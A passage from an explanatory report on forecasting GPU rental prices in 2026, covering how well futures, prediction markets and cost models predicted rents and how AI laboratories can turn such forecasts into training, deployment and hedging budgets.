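The same calculation works for used GPUs. Friedman, in *How GPUs Became the Newest Financial Asset*, puts the resale price of an H100 more than two years old at $7,000 to $12,000. With the same hours and running costs, a buyer who wants a 10% return over three more years would need an average rent of $0.80 to $1.09 an hour, far below the October 2025 low of $1.70 for one-year contracts. Buyers may have expected rents to collapse, but as with used A100s, part of the gap probably exists because the resale price doesn't cover the server, network and power.

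### How a new chip limits an old one's rent

Forward curves for different chips also constrain each other. A customer who can use either chip won't pay more for the old one than the same work would cost on the new one:

highest rent for the old chip = rent for the new chip ÷ how many times faster the new chip is.

In late November 2026, a B200 rented for $9.52 and an H100 for $2.95. If the B200 does a certain job 2.5 times as fast, a customer should pay at most $3.81 for an H100, and the actual rent is already below that limit. If new supply lowers the B200's rent to $5.00, the limit falls to $2.00 and the H100's rent has to drop by about a third. A forward curve with the B200 at $5.00 and the H100 at $2.50 in the same month would be hard to justify for that job.

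Over several years, the limit should fall as hardware improves. *To Store or To Regenerate?* (2026) estimates that computing power gets 30% cheaper a year, or 41% if each chip uses the least precise numbers it supports. If rents for new chips followed those trends, the $3.81 limit would fall to $1.31 or $0.78 after three years.

In practice, the limit is imprecise. Silicon Data found that the performance of rented Nvidia GPUs can vary by up to 38%, according to the news site Transformer. The limit can also rise when the new chips are scarce, as Blackwell chips were in early 2026.

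### A 2026 model of compute prices

*A Defaultable-Commodity Framework for Compute Capacity Contracts* (2026) builds obsolescence into the forward price by reducing today's rent at a rate based on Nvidia's release schedule. It argues that compute has no single correct forward price, because traders can't fully hedge against a seller's failure or a sudden loss of value when a new chip arrives.

Its main example starts in late 2024, when an H100 rents for $2.58 an hour on a marketplace, and prices an hour to be delivered in late 2026. A decline of 25% a year, compounded continuously, gives $1.57. The model then includes a 16% chance that the H100 will have reached a later stage of its life, where the forward price is $1.04. The average, weighted by probability, is $1.49. A buyer who signs directly with CoreWeave also faces about a 13% chance that the company fails within two years. Adjusting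 for that risk, likely compensation and outages lowers the price to $1.37. Exchange futures avoid this deduction because a clearing house guarantees payment.

For the first year, the marketplace rent stayed close to the model's predicted path, falling to $1.95 by the second half of 2025. But the paper attributes much of that fall to oversupply, so the match is weak evidence that obsolescence lowers rents as the model assumes. By September 2026 the median H100 on Vast.ai rented for $2.00, well above the model's $1.49. The model leaves out swings in demand, so it could not have predicted the shortage.

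The model also assigns no premium to risks that traders can't hedge. The paper calls this a convention and says that cautious traders would demand a premium. A forward price from such a model therefore looks more like a pure forecast than a real futures price would, because the model leaves out most of what makes a futures price differ from a forecast.

### When a planner can read the curve as a forecast

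The premium matters to a planner who uses the futures curve as a forecast without trading on it, but a company that hedges with futures can ignore the premium and budget from the price it pays.

That planner can treat the curve as a rough forecast if a plausible premium would not change the decision. A project that makes sense at any rent below $3.60 can safely go ahead when futures are at $3.00, because the premium would have to reach 60 cents, or 20% of the futures price, to change the decision. If the limit is $3.10, a 15-cent premium could change it.

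For a futures price to be a useful forecast, its contract month also needs active trading by speculators with enough capital to take either side. *The Graded Kilobyte* (2026), a design for a market in AI inference, relies on arbitrageurs to close the gap between the forward curve and the spot price. Because inference can't be stored, they can do so only by betting on their own forecasts. If few of them trade a given month, its price may mostly reflect one large hedger's orders.

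Before concluding from a fall in the futures curve that the market expects lower rents, the planner should check whether hedging has changed. A new rule from lenders could move futures prices by 10 cents without changing anyone's forecast. If GPU purchase prices and the futures curves for newer chips also fall, lower expected rents are a more likely explanation, though heavy hedging could move those prices too.

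Measuring the average premium and subtracting it would be simpler, but that takes a long record. *Pricing and Semi-static Hedging of Green Pay-as-produced Power Purchase Agreements* (2026) compares German power futures with the spot prices that followed and warns against treating the difference as a risk premium. The difference also includes the effect of every surprise after the trade.

Unexpected changes in GPU rents are large enough to make a premium in futures prices hard to detect. The Defaultable-Commodity paper puts the volatility of marketplace rents at about 35% a year, which implies a typical error of 17.5% over three months. To distinguish a steady 5% premium from luck, a researcher would need about 49 separate three-month periods ((2 × 17.5 ÷ 5)² = 49), or about 12 years of data, and few H100s are likely to be running by then.

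## How accurate the forecasts have been

Anyone can compare a single forecast with the price that followed, whereas measuring a risk premium takes years of data. Few such comparisons exist yet because the GPU markets opened only in 2026. Traders' forecasts for a few days ahead have mostly matched the current price. Over several months, both traders' forecasts and the current price indicated little about how far rents for the newest chips would rise. Forecasts for several years ahead go back further, and they were more accurate for hardware costs than for rents.

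### Scoring a forecast

The simplest measure is the percentage error:

percentage error = 100 × (forecast − actual price) ÷ actual price.

Suppose a laboratory forecasts in January that an H100 will rent for $3.30 in June, and the actual rent is $3.60. The error is −8.3%. People usually summarise many forecasts by taking the mean or median of the errors, ignoring their signs. The median can hide an occasional large error. If a laboratory's forecasts are 3% out in eleven months and 60% out in the twelfth, its median error is 3%.

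An error of 8.3% may be impressive or poor, depending on how much the price moved. The usual yardstick is the no-change forecast, which assumes that the future price will equal today's:

skill = 1 − (forecaster's average error ÷ average error of the no-change forecast).

If the H100 rented for $3.00 in January, the no-change forecast missed by 60 cents and the laboratory's forecast missed by 30 cents, so the laboratory's skill is 0.5. If the January rent was $3.50, the no-change forecast missed by only 10 cents, and the laboratory's skill is −2, which means its forecast was less accurate than assuming the price would stay the same.

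In principle, the no-change forecast should be easier to beat for compute than for copper. When everyone expects a shortage of copper, its price rises immediately because buyers can stockpile it, but an expected shortage of GPUs need not raise today's rental prices because GPU time can't be stored.

Researchers often square the errors before averaging them, which gives large misses more weight. For example, one forecaster might miss by 10 cents in each of four months, while another is exactly right in three months and misses by 36 cents in the other. The second has the smaller average error, 9 cents, but its average squared error is more than three times the first's. A laboratory that can absorb small overruns but not a big one should prefer the first forecaster.

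Forecasts of probabilities need a different measure, usually the Brier score:

Brier score = (probability − outcome)²,

where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. For example, the 30-cent Kalshi contract that Roberts described, on the H200 averaging more than $5 in August, scores 0.49 if the average was above $5 and 0.09 if it wasn't. Ornn's index stood at $4.99 on 17 August, so a few cents could separate a good score from a bad one.

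Judging a market therefore takes many such scores. With enough of them, one can also check calibration, or whether events priced at 30 cents happen about 30% of the time. Even with 100 independent events at that price, luck alone typically moves the count four or five away from 30.

### Two days ahead

For the data firm Allium, Denk and Shehdula used figures from late July 2026 to test Kalshi's prices in six weekly B200 markets that had already settled. Two days before settlement, according to Benzinga, the price implied by trading was within 2.2% of that day's spot price but a median of 10% away from the final price. For example, if the B200 rented for $6.00 that day, the implied price would be between about $5.87 and $6.13, and the final price would typically be nearer $5.45 or $6.67.

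Allium concluded that traders were mostly following the spot price. Based on its figures, a no-change forecast would have had a median error of roughly 8% to 12%, assuming the implied price was never more than 2.2% from spot. Kalshi's 10% error is in the middle of that range, so its traders may have done slightly better or slightly worse than a no-change forecast.

A forecast that stays close to the spot price may still be a reasonable one. If nobody knows which way rents will move over the next two days, today's price is the best forecast available, and the 10% error mainly shows how unstable the index was. Ornn's B200 index rose from $4.22 on 21 June to about $7.09 on 20 July, an average of 3.6% every two days, so a typical miss of 10% suggests that it moved in jumps. Prices were calmer in late November. Going by the weekly changes EconoTimes gave for 28 November, a no-change forecast made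 a week earlier would have missed by 2% for the H100, 5% for the B200, 6% for the B300 and 13% for the H200.

Benzinga replied, correctly, that six contracts from a market's first weeks are far too few for a firm verdict. Even if the six weeks were independent, a range between two of the observed errors would have to run from the smallest to the largest to contain the true median error with 95% confidence. The contracts also covered consecutive or nearly consecutive weeks for a single chip, so they probably contain less information than six independent tests would.

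A hedge works if its payout tracks the hedger's costs, whether or not anyone predicted those costs. Errors of this size therefore don't show that the contracts aren't ready for serious hedging, although Roberts reports that Allium also concluded they do. A price that can move 10% in two days is a good reason to want a hedge. The lack of trading is a much better argument against hedging on Kalshi.

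Benzinga suggested watching whether Kalshi's prices begin to move before the spot price does. Nobody appears to have published a test of this by early December. Kong and colleagues' forecasts for a few hours ahead lack a comparison with the no-change forecast.

### One to six months ahead

Over longer periods, the no-change forecast did badly in 2026. The table applies it to the B200, using the Ornn prices quoted earlier.

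| Forecast made | Price then | Date forecast | Price on that date | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early March | $2.31 | Late April | $4.95 | −53% |
| Late April | $4.95 | 30 May | $6.11 | −19% |
| 30 May | $6.11 | 21 June | $4.22 | +45% |
| 21 June | $4.22 | 20 July | $7.09 | −40% |
| 20 July | $7.09 | 17 August | $6.17 | +15% |
| 17 August | $6.17 | Early September | $6.38 | −3% |
| Early September | $6.38 | Early December | $8.92 | −28% |

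The no-change forecast's median miss is 28%, and most of the periods are only three to seven weeks long. These dates somewhat overstate the typical miss, because analysts tend to write about prices at peaks and after sharp moves. Still, a forecaster who missed the B200's price by 20% a month ahead might well have beaten the no-change forecast.

Prices for older chips were steadier. The H100 went from $2.74 in mid-October, a transaction figure from EconoTimes, to $2.95 in late November. A no-change forecast would have been 7% too low, although the two figures may not measure the same thing. Over five months, the H100's price also moved a lot. By Dune's figures, the price implied by Kalshi trading in March was 38% too low as a forecast for August. B200 and H200 prices rose by roughly 80%, so their March prices were about 44% too low as forecasts.

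On 27 April, with the B200 at $4.95, the investor Tunguz wrote that the price would likely settle above $5.00 for the summer, and that short-term prices lead contract prices by about 90 days. The price forecast was mostly right. The index dipped to $4.22 in June but was above $6 in each of the July, August and early September readings. The forecast was also easy to get right, because $5.00 was only five cents above the price at the time and the forecast had no upper limit. A company that had budgeted $5.00 would have been 29% short at the July price.

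Kalshi's forward curves were nearly flat, so they did about as well as the no-change forecast. A no-change forecast made in mid-August was 31% too low for the B200 by early December. It was 27% too low for the H200 and 7% too low for the H100, compared with late-November figures from EconoTimes.

### The June contracts on November rents

In mid-June 2026, Kalshi's prices implied a 49% chance that the B200 would average more than $4.50 in November and a 23% chance that the H200 would average more than $6.50.

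The B200's price almost certainly passed its threshold. EconoTimes put it at $9.52 on 28 November and implied it was about $9.09 a week earlier. The contracts settle on Ornn's index, which was at $8.92 in early December.

The H200 forecast is harder to judge. The chip's rental price rose 14.7% in the week to 28 November, from about $6.00 to $6.88. If the price climbed steadily that week and then stayed at $6.88, it would have needed to average about $6.49 over the first 20 days of November for the whole month to average $6.50. That could have happened if the price had dropped to $6.00 just before the rise. The monthly average probably fell short of $6.50, but EconoTimes doesn't name the index it used, and Ornn's may have moved differently.

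The table gives scores for these two forecasts and for the year-end Polymarket odds that Armani recorded in mid-August. The year-end contracts hadn't settled by 5 December, so their scores assume the more likely outcome.

| Forecast | Probability | Likely outcome | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| B200 averages above $4.50 in November | 49% | Yes | 0.26 |
| H200 averages above $6.50 in November | 23% | No | 0.05 |
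| B200 ends 2026 below $6.00 | 65% | No | 0.42 |
| H200 ends 2026 below $5.00 | 60% | No | 0.36 |

The average score is 0.27, slightly worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% every time. If the H200's rent did average more than $6.50 in November, the score for that forecast becomes 0.59 and the average rises to 0.41. Whether the traders did about as well as answering 50% every time or much worse therefore depends on one uncertain result. The four forecasts are also closer to one test than to four, because they all depended on the autumn rise in rents, and anyone who failed to foresee it would have done badly on most of them.

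The 49% for the B200 may not represent anyone's forecast, because the contract had almost no trading. If the best offers were 10 cents to buy and 88 cents to sell, for example, a site that displays the midpoint would also show 49%, although any belief between 10% and 88% would fit those offers. If the number does represent a forecast, it looks like another forecast of little change. It implies a median of about $4.50, and Ornn's index was then falling from $6.11 on 30 May to $4.22 on 21 June.

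For that reason, a forecast from such a market, whether right or wrong, is weak evidence about how well prediction markets work in general. A useful record would include the price and the best offers to buy and sell on the day of the forecast.

### Whether more trading would help

Some GPU markets have had very few participants. One contract on the H200 reaching $6.00 by the end of May had 18 traders and 31 transactions, according to Struct. In Robinhood's listing *Price of NVIDIA H200 compute by Dec 31, 2026*, a contract that paid if the price was above $6.09 cost 17 cents, while one that paid above $5.79 cost 16 cents, even though the second would pay whenever the first did. The one-cent difference may have been too small for traders to bother correcting.

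An analysis in the magazine Asterisk (2026) tested whether forecasts improve when more people trade, using markets on subjects other than AI compute. It covered 5,703 settled markets on Kalshi and Polymarket from January 2024 to early March 2026, on subjects such as conflicts, tariffs and interest rates. It left out sports and other categories with no practical use. The analysis compared prices 7, 30 and 90 days before settlement with the outcomes.

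Among markets that lasted at least 90 days, about a quarter of the total, those with more trading were more accurate. Among shorter markets, the analysis found no statistically significant link between trading volume and accuracy. It suggests that popular subjects may attract less-informed traders, or that high volume may come from a few people placing very large bets. The comparison is also observational, so heavily traded markets may be on subjects that are easier or harder to forecast. The writer runs a company that provides AI forecasters, which compete with prediction markets.

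If the same pattern holds for GPUs, more trading should help most with contracts like the June ones on November rental prices, which had over five months to run. It may help less with weekly contracts, where the main problem in Allium's test was a volatile index.

Asterisk also describes errors in thin markets. In 2021, Kalshi ran weekly markets on Covid cases and vaccinations that attracted an average of $8,000 each. One gave a 3% chance that Germany would exceed 35,000 cases in a week in late December, shortly before the Omicron variant arrived. Cases passed the threshold, which gave the forecast a Brier score of 0.94. A single miss proves little, since a 3% event should happen about once in 33 attempts, but Asterisk counts several big misses in that series. With both Omicron and the sudden demand for AI agents that raised GPU rents in early 2026, recent data were a poor guide, and a thin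 market gave few well-informed people a reason to correct the price.

### The 2024 case that H100 rents had collapsed

In October 2024, Latent Space's essay *$2 H100s* argued that the GPU bubble had burst. H100s that had once rented for as much as $8 an hour were available from several sellers for about $2. The essay attributed the drop to a glut, because companies were reselling GPU time they had reserved but didn't need, and good open models gave smaller companies less reason to train their own.

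The table gives scores for two readings of that argument. In the first, rents would stay at $2.00. In the second, they would fall from $2.00 by half over five years, the rate assumed in the essay's cost model.

| Forecast from October 2024 | Error in October 2025 (rent $1.70) | Error in November 2026 (rent $2.95) |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at $2.00 | +18% | −32% |
| Halves over five years | +2% | −49% |

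The forecast of falling rents was almost exactly right after one year, in 2025, but by 2026 it was much less accurate than the other forecast. There wasn't enough data in either year to judge the forecasting method.

The rents in the table come from different kinds of rental, so the errors are approximate. When similar rentals are compared, the essay's forecast was more accurate at the cheap end of the market, where the median H100 on Vast.ai still rented for $2.00 in September 2026, but it was wrong about the wider market. Open models also didn't have the effect the essay predicted, because companies that used them instead of training their own still needed GPUs to run them, and agents greatly increased how much they ran.

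A more elaborate model wasn't much better at this horizon. The Defaultable-Commodity paper's figure for late 2026 was 26% below the Vast.ai median, while a no-change forecast from late 2024 was 29% too high. The model was slightly closer, but the paper was published in 2026, so its assumptions could have been chosen after most of those two years had passed.

The 2026 rise in rents may be as temporary as the 2024 fall, given the unsold servers that The Information reported in late November. A forecaster who now assumes that rents will keep rising would be repeating the mistake of 2024, when forecasters assumed that rents would keep falling.

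### The 2020 assumption about hardware prices

Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, made a much longer-term forecast in the 2020 draft report *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors*. The report estimated when it might become affordable to train an AI system that would transform the economy. It assumed that the computation a dollar buys would double about every 2.5 years, or grow by 32% a year.

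Cotra's assumed rate of improvement matches Epoch AI's long-run trend, but it is slower than the 49% a year that Epoch AI measured for 2023 to 2025 and just outside that estimate's 90% confidence interval. Over those three years, Cotra's rate gives 2.3 times as much computation per dollar, about 30% less than the 3.3 times that the measured rate gives.

Had the test ended in mid-2024, before buyers moved to Blackwell, Cotra's rate would have looked far too fast. When a test covers less than a full generation of chips, its result depends mostly on its start and end dates.

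This is a good result for a forecast made in 2020, but it concerns the cost of hardware, not the price of renting it, which rose steeply in early 2026. Someone planning AI investment for the 2030s could reasonably use the 2.5-year doubling time, but a laboratory that used it to set its 2026 budget would have budgeted too little.

### What oil futures show

Oil futures have traded heavily for decades, giving oil a far longer record than compute. If heavy trading were enough to produce good forecasts, oil futures should easily beat a forecast that the price won't change.

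*What Do We Learn from the Price of Crude Oil Futures?* (Alquist and Kilian, 2010) compared oil futures prices with the spot prices that followed, at horizons of up to a year. By average squared error, the futures tended to be less accurate than a no-change forecast, which assumes the spot price will stay where it is. This was because the gap between futures and spot prices varied a great deal, largely due to the convenience yield, the benefit of having oil on hand. When refiners fear a shortage, they pay extra for oil they can use now. This pushes the spot price above the futures price, but the gap reflects their fear of a shortage more than any expected fall in price.

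Reeve and Vigfusson (2011) were more positive in *Evaluating the Forecasting Performance of Commodity Futures Prices*, which covers a range of commodities. They found that futures generally beat the no-change forecast by a small margin, and by a considerable one when the futures price was far from the spot price. Both methods clearly beat a forecast that extended recent trends.

The two studies are more consistent than their conclusions suggest. A futures price close to the spot price can't improve much on the no-change forecast, which is simply the current spot price, and this was the case in Allium's test. A large gap can contain information about future prices, but for a storable good it can also reflect the convenience yield.

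Compute futures would not have that problem, since nobody keeps a stock of GPU-hours, and for that reason they could be better forecasts than oil futures. They could also be worse, because risk premiums may be large while there are few speculators, and because oil traders have had decades to learn from their mistakes. The finding about trends probably applies more directly to compute. In the 2024 example, the forecast that extended the decline was less accurate after two years than the no-change forecast.

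### Forecasts that haven't come due

For some of the most relevant methods, there is nothing to score yet.

| Forecast | Available since | First useful test |
|---|---|---|
| Polymarket ladder for the H200 in December | 2026 | January 2027 |
| Silicon Data forward curves | Spring 2026 | Spring 2027, for one year ahead |
| Kalshi forward curves | July to September 2026 | July 2027, for one year ahead |
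| CME futures | Not yet trading | 2028 at the earliest, for one year ahead |

CME's contracts have no forecasting record because of the regulatory delay that Campbell reported. Kalshi's record ends with the government order that Albergotti and Hoffman reported in September. Anyone who saved Kalshi's earlier curves can still test their accuracy, but the curves cover only a couple of months, all under the same market conditions.

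Silicon Data's curves provide a fair test only if the firm published them in advance. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported the curves as new in April, so any curve dated earlier may be a reconstruction that the firm calculated when it already knew how rents had changed.

SiliconANGLE also reports the firm's finding that long contracts weren't always cheaper than on-demand rental, because some companies were willing to pay above the current rate to secure GPUs. Rents for the newest chips did rise afterwards, but the premium isn't clear evidence that those companies predicted the rise. They were paying for guaranteed access in a shortage, and might have paid the same premium if they had expected rents to stay flat.

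The December ladder is the earliest good test. Figures on Macro Markets give it an expected price of about $6.34, well below the latest available price of $6.88. The markets in Allium's test had expected prices closer to the latest price, and traders had staked far less money on them. If the December average is below $6.61, the traders were closer than a forecast that the price would stay at $6.88. However, the $6.88 comes from an unnamed index cited by EconoTimes, which may account for part of the gap, so a fair comparison should start from Ornn's own price on 5 December.

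No public market has yet tested a forecast of GPU rental prices made a full year ahead. For longer horizons, the only evidence comes from essays, cost models and hardware trends, and nobody had money at stake on the rental price in a particular month.

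## Using price forecasts in training and deployment budgets

A laboratory that plans to start a three-month training run on 1,000 H100s in six months will need 2.19 million GPU-hours, at 730 hours a month. At $2.50 per GPU-hour, the run would cost about $5.5 million. That price is between the $2.00 median on Vast.ai in September 2026 and the $2.95 implied price of late November. A budget at that price has roughly an even chance of being too small, so the laboratory also needs to know how far the price could move.

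### From one price to a budget range

Marketplace rents have had a volatility of about 35% a year, by the Defaultable-Commodity paper's estimate, which gives a typical error of 25% over six months (35% × √0.5). The usual way to turn this into a range is to assume that the logarithm of the price follows a bell curve:

price = median × e^(z × typical error),

where z is 0.84 for a price with a 20% chance of being exceeded, 1.28 for 10% and 1.64 for 5%.

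| Chance that the rent is higher | Rent per GPU-hour | Cost of the run | Reserve above $5.5 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | $1.81 | $4.0 million | – |
| 50% | $2.50 | $5.5 million | none |
| 20% | $3.09 | $6.8 million | $1.3 million |
| 10% | $3.44 | $7.5 million | $2.1 million |
| 5% | $3.77 | $8.3 million | $2.8 million |

A laboratory that accepts a one-in-ten chance of overspending therefore budgets $5.5 million and holds another $2.1 million in reserve. The average rent is $2.58, slightly above the median, because rents have more room to rise than to fall. If a prediction market has a well-traded ladder of contracts for the right month, the laboratory can skip the formula and find the threshold whose contract costs 10 cents.

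The reserve depends on the assumed typical forecast error of 25%. B200 rental prices often moved that much within weeks in 2026. If the typical error is 50%, the reserve needed to keep the chance of a shortfall to one in ten rises from $2.1 million to $4.9 million.

The number of hours is also uncertain, since runs crash and researchers restart them. If the hours have a typical error of 15%, independent of the price error, the combined error increases only from 25% to 29% (√(25² + 15²)), and the reserve rises to $2.5 million.

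A group on a fixed grant can't hold a reserve of that size, so it has to plan a smaller run. At $3.44 an hour, $5.5 million pays for about 1.6 million GPU-hours, or 73% of the original plan. It helps to decide in advance which experiments to drop.

### Commit now or rent later

Suppose a neocloud offers to fix the price today. The laboratory should compare the offer with what it expects to pay if it waits, which depends on more than the forecast rent. It might cancel the run, in which case it has to sublet the GPUs at a loss. It might also wait and then find no GPUs, as many renters did in March 2026. The highest fixed price worth accepting is

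break-even price = (1 − c) × W + c × S,

where c is the chance of cancelling, W is the expected cost of renting later, including the cost of a shortage, and S is the rent from subletting.

The table uses an expected rent of $2.58 and a subletting rent of $1.50. In a shortage, the laboratory pays Amazon's September on-demand price of $6.88.

| Case | Break-even price |
|---|---|
| The run is certain and GPUs are available | $2.58 |
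| 20% chance of cancelling | $2.36 |
| 10% chance of a shortage | $3.01 |
| Both | $2.71 |

Together, these two risks move the break-even price by 65 cents, more than most revisions to a price forecast would. A laboratory that spends weeks on the forecast and only a few minutes estimating the chance of cancelling is probably dividing its time badly.

If the offer is $2.40 and both risks apply, the laboratory should sign. A new forecast that lowers the expected rent from $2.58 to $2.30 reduces the break-even price to $2.51, so the laboratory should still sign. Only an expected rent below $2.15 would change the decision.

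The same reasoning can be used to value the forecast itself. For simplicity, assume that the run is certain, GPUs are available, and the rent in six months is equally likely to be $1.90 or $3.26. The average is $2.58, so without a forecast the laboratory accepts the $2.40 offer. With a perfect forecast, it would wait if the rent was going to be $1.90, saving 50 cents half the time. The forecast is therefore worth 25 cents on average, or about $550,000 for the run.

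A forecaster who is right 70% of the time is worth much less. When this forecaster predicts $1.90, the expected rent is $2.31 (0.7 × $1.90 + 0.3 × $3.26), so waiting saves 9 cents. The forecaster predicts $1.90 half the time, which makes the forecasts worth about $100,000. At 60% accuracy, the expected rent after a prediction of $1.90 is $2.44, which is above the offer, so the laboratory signs whatever the forecaster says and the forecasts are worth nothing. In this example, forecasts must be right more than 63% of the time to be worth anything, and no GPU price forecast has a long enough record to show that it would do better than that six months ahead.

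Some sellers let customers cancel early. This right would save the laboratory 90 cents per GPU-hour (the $2.40 rent minus $1.50 from subletting) in the 20% of cases where the laboratory would use it, so it is worth up to 18 cents per GPU-hour. Prices for flexible capacity have exceeded those for long contracts by far more than that. Cape Fear Advisors cites an HSBC estimate that SpaceX's deals with Anthropic and Google, which either side can end on 90 days' notice after an initial period, bring in $22 million to $50 million per megawatt a year. At 480 GPUs per megawatt, that is $5.20 to $11.90 per GPU-hour, compared with $2.30 to $4.40 for five-year contracts. Most of the difference is probably a premium for getting GPUs immediately.

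Signing a contract reduces the risk of having no GPUs but doesn't remove it. In the filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic warns that some of its suppliers depend on outside financing and may deliver late, raise the price or fail to deliver. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) notes that $34.9 billion of Anthropic's commitment to the neocloud Lambda ends if Lambda doesn't secure the lease on a facility. A small laboratory with one supplier should still include some chance of a shortage in its calculations after it signs.

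### How long to commit, and whether to buy

Neoclouds often prefer to rent for at least a year. A longer contract may have a lower hourly rate, but the laboratory in the example needs only three months. The year pays off if the laboratory uses the GPUs for more than a certain share of it:

break-even share = (F − S) ÷ (P − S),

where F is the contract price, P the short-term price and S the subletting rent. With a one-year contract at $2.00 and short-term rental at $2.50, the laboratory would have to use the GPUs for 80% of the year if it can't sublet, and for 50% if it can sublet them at $1.50. Three months is 25%, so the shorter rental is better in both cases. The answer changes only if the short-term price exceeds $3.50 and subletting is possible.

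The laboratory may be unable to afford the deposit on a one-year contract anyway. The year costs $17.5 million, and SemiAnalysis reports that the shortage allowed sellers to negotiate larger prepayments. A 25% prepayment, for example, would be $4.4 million, most of the budget for the three-month run. SemiAnalysis also found that sellers had begun to choose contract start and end dates to suit their own inventory, so in a tight market the laboratory may not be offered a three-month contract.

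Buying is an even longer commitment. Under the earlier assumptions ($40,000 per installed H100, five years, 10% cost of capital), each GPU costs about $14,060 a year including colocation, whether or not it is used. A laboratory that used its GPUs for three months a year would pay $6.42 per useful hour. Buying is cheaper than renting at $2.50 an hour only if the GPU is in use more than 64% of the time. If rents average $1.80 over the five years, that threshold rises to 89%. Purchase prices also change. Xing reports that H100s rose from about $25,000 to over $40,000 during the 2023 shortage.

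Even the largest buyers own little of what they use. Anthropic spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026 and had signed about $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started, according to Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026). Under an arrangement it calls Anthropic Direct, the company leases chips in dedicated facilities. It secures the data-centre space early and commits to particular chips later, when it knows better what it needs. This order is sensible because buildings and power take years to obtain, while chips improve every year.

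### Which chip, and whether to delay

The choice of chip depends on the cost of the whole job. If a B200 runs this training job 2.5 times as fast as an H100, the job needs 400 B200s, for a total of 876,000 GPU-hours.

| Date in 2026 | H100 price | Run on H100s | B200 price | Run on B200s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | $2.35 | $5.1 million | $2.31 | $2.0 million |
| Late November | $2.95 | $6.5 million | $9.52 | $8.3 million |

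The March prices come from different measures, a one-year contract for the H100 and Ornn's index for the B200, but the gap is too wide for this difference to explain. The B200 was by far the better buy in March, if one was available, but by November the H100 was the better buy. A laboratory that can run its software on either chip should therefore delay choosing if waiting costs little, and forecast the ratio of the two prices as well as their level. Prices of closely related chips can also diverge. In the week to 28 November, EconoTimes reported a 4.7% rise for the B200 and a 5.7% fall for the B300.

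This is also a problem for anyone who budgets in a standard unit of compute. *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* (2026) describes one unit equal to an hour of 16-bit arithmetic on an H100, with preset conversion rates for other chips. If an hour on a B200 counted as 2.5 units, a unit bought on B200s would have cost $0.92 in March and $3.81 in November.

Planners can estimate the cost of delay. Kong and colleagues assume that a job keeps its full value until a deadline, then loses it in a straight line to zero. If the finished model is worth $8 million on time and nothing a year later, each month's delay costs $667,000, or 30 cents per GPU-hour. To offset that, a $2.50 rent would have to fall 12% in a month. Hardware progress alone would not be enough, since a 49% yearly gain in computation per dollar is equivalent to a rent cut of only about 8 cents a month.

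A glut might justify waiting. The unsold servers that The Information reported in late November gave a laboratory with no deadline a reason to wait, particularly if it was about to sign a one-year contract. That reason was weaker for a laboratory whose results would be out of date by spring.

### Budgets for deployment

Training has a planned size. A company that runs a model for users doesn't know how much they will use it, and its bill depends on four quantities:

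cost = tokens served ÷ (tokens per GPU-hour × share of capacity in use) × price per GPU-hour.

In a hypothetical example, a company expects its service to produce 600 billion tokens a month. An H100 at full load produces 2 million tokens an hour, but demand peaks in the daytime, so the company uses only 60% of its capacity on average. It therefore needs 500,000 GPU-hours a month, or about 685 GPUs, which costs $1.25 million a month at $2.50 per GPU-hour.

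| Change | Monthly cost |
|---|---|
| None | $1.25 million |
| Price rises 30% | $1.63 million |
| Demand doubles | $2.50 million |
| Capacity in use falls to 40% | $1.88 million |
| Software produces 50% more tokens per GPU-hour | $0.83 million |
| Demand doubles and price rises 30% | $3.25 million |

Speeding up the software by half saves more here than any plausible price forecast could. For most young services, demand is the largest uncertainty. If the price forecast has a typical error of 25% and the demand forecast has one of 50%, there is a one-in-ten chance that the cost will exceed $2.6 million. If only the price were uncertain, that threshold would be $1.7 million.

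The two errors aren't independent either. Demand from coding agents filled AI companies' servers in early 2026 and also raised the rent on them. With a correlation of 0.5 between demand and price, the one-in-ten figure becomes $2.9 million. How much this hurts a company depends on how it charges customers. When demand doubles, a company that charges by the token collects more revenue, but one that charges a flat subscription has to cover the higher cost without extra revenue.

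Even the largest buyers revise their plans a lot. OpenAI gave investors a compute target of around $600 billion in February 2026 and a figure of $856 billion in July, about 43% higher, according to *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (Stan, 2026).

A serving company can usually commit to some of the GPUs it may need and rent more when demand requires it. The break-even share for contract length also applies here, but as a probability. The company should commit to another GPU as long as the chance of needing it exceeds (F − S) ÷ (P − S). With a contract price (F) of $2.00, a short-term price (P) of $2.50 and no subletting (S = 0), the required chance is 80%. If demand has a median of 685 GPUs and a typical error of 50%, the company has an 80% chance of needing at least 450 GPUs, so it should commit to 450. If it expects short-term rents of $4.00, the required chance drops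 to 50% and it should commit to 685. Even a small change in the price forecast can therefore change how many GPUs it should commit to.

Anthropic's accounts show both sides of this trade-off. About 80% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from business customers who pay for what they use, and many can cut back or leave with little notice. But Anthropic must pay for much of its compute whether or not anyone uses it. In *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, Kahn (2026) calls this a mismatch and reports that the company has been moving business customers to multi-year deals with minimum payments.

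Demand then exceeded the compute Anthropic had committed to. In the third quarter it took delivery of $5.0 billion of compute on short-term commitments, which it said cost "significantly more" than its multi-year capacity. Compute and infrastructure costs rose from 48 to 58 cents per dollar of revenue. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports that an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter became a loss of $567 million in the third. According to the filing, the loss came mainly from the short-term compute and from $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching donations. Renting at short notice may still have been the right choice, since turning customers away also loses revenue.

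Companies that buy tokens from a model provider instead of renting GPUs need a different forecast. Silicon Data publishes a daily index of token prices, but each company's bill will depend heavily on which model it uses and how many tokens each task takes.

### How much to hedge

A laboratory that can't fix its rent could buy futures, or a private contract that pays out when an index rises. If the index always moved exactly as the laboratory's own price does, it should hedge every GPU-hour. In practice the two diverge, and this is called basis risk. The less closely they move together, the smaller the hedge should be:

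best hedge ratio = correlation × (volatility of own price ÷ volatility of index).

The formula comes from minimising the variance of the laboratory's cost after the hedge. For a hedge ratio h, the variance is

(own volatility)² + h² × (index volatility)² − 2 × h × correlation × own volatility × index volatility.

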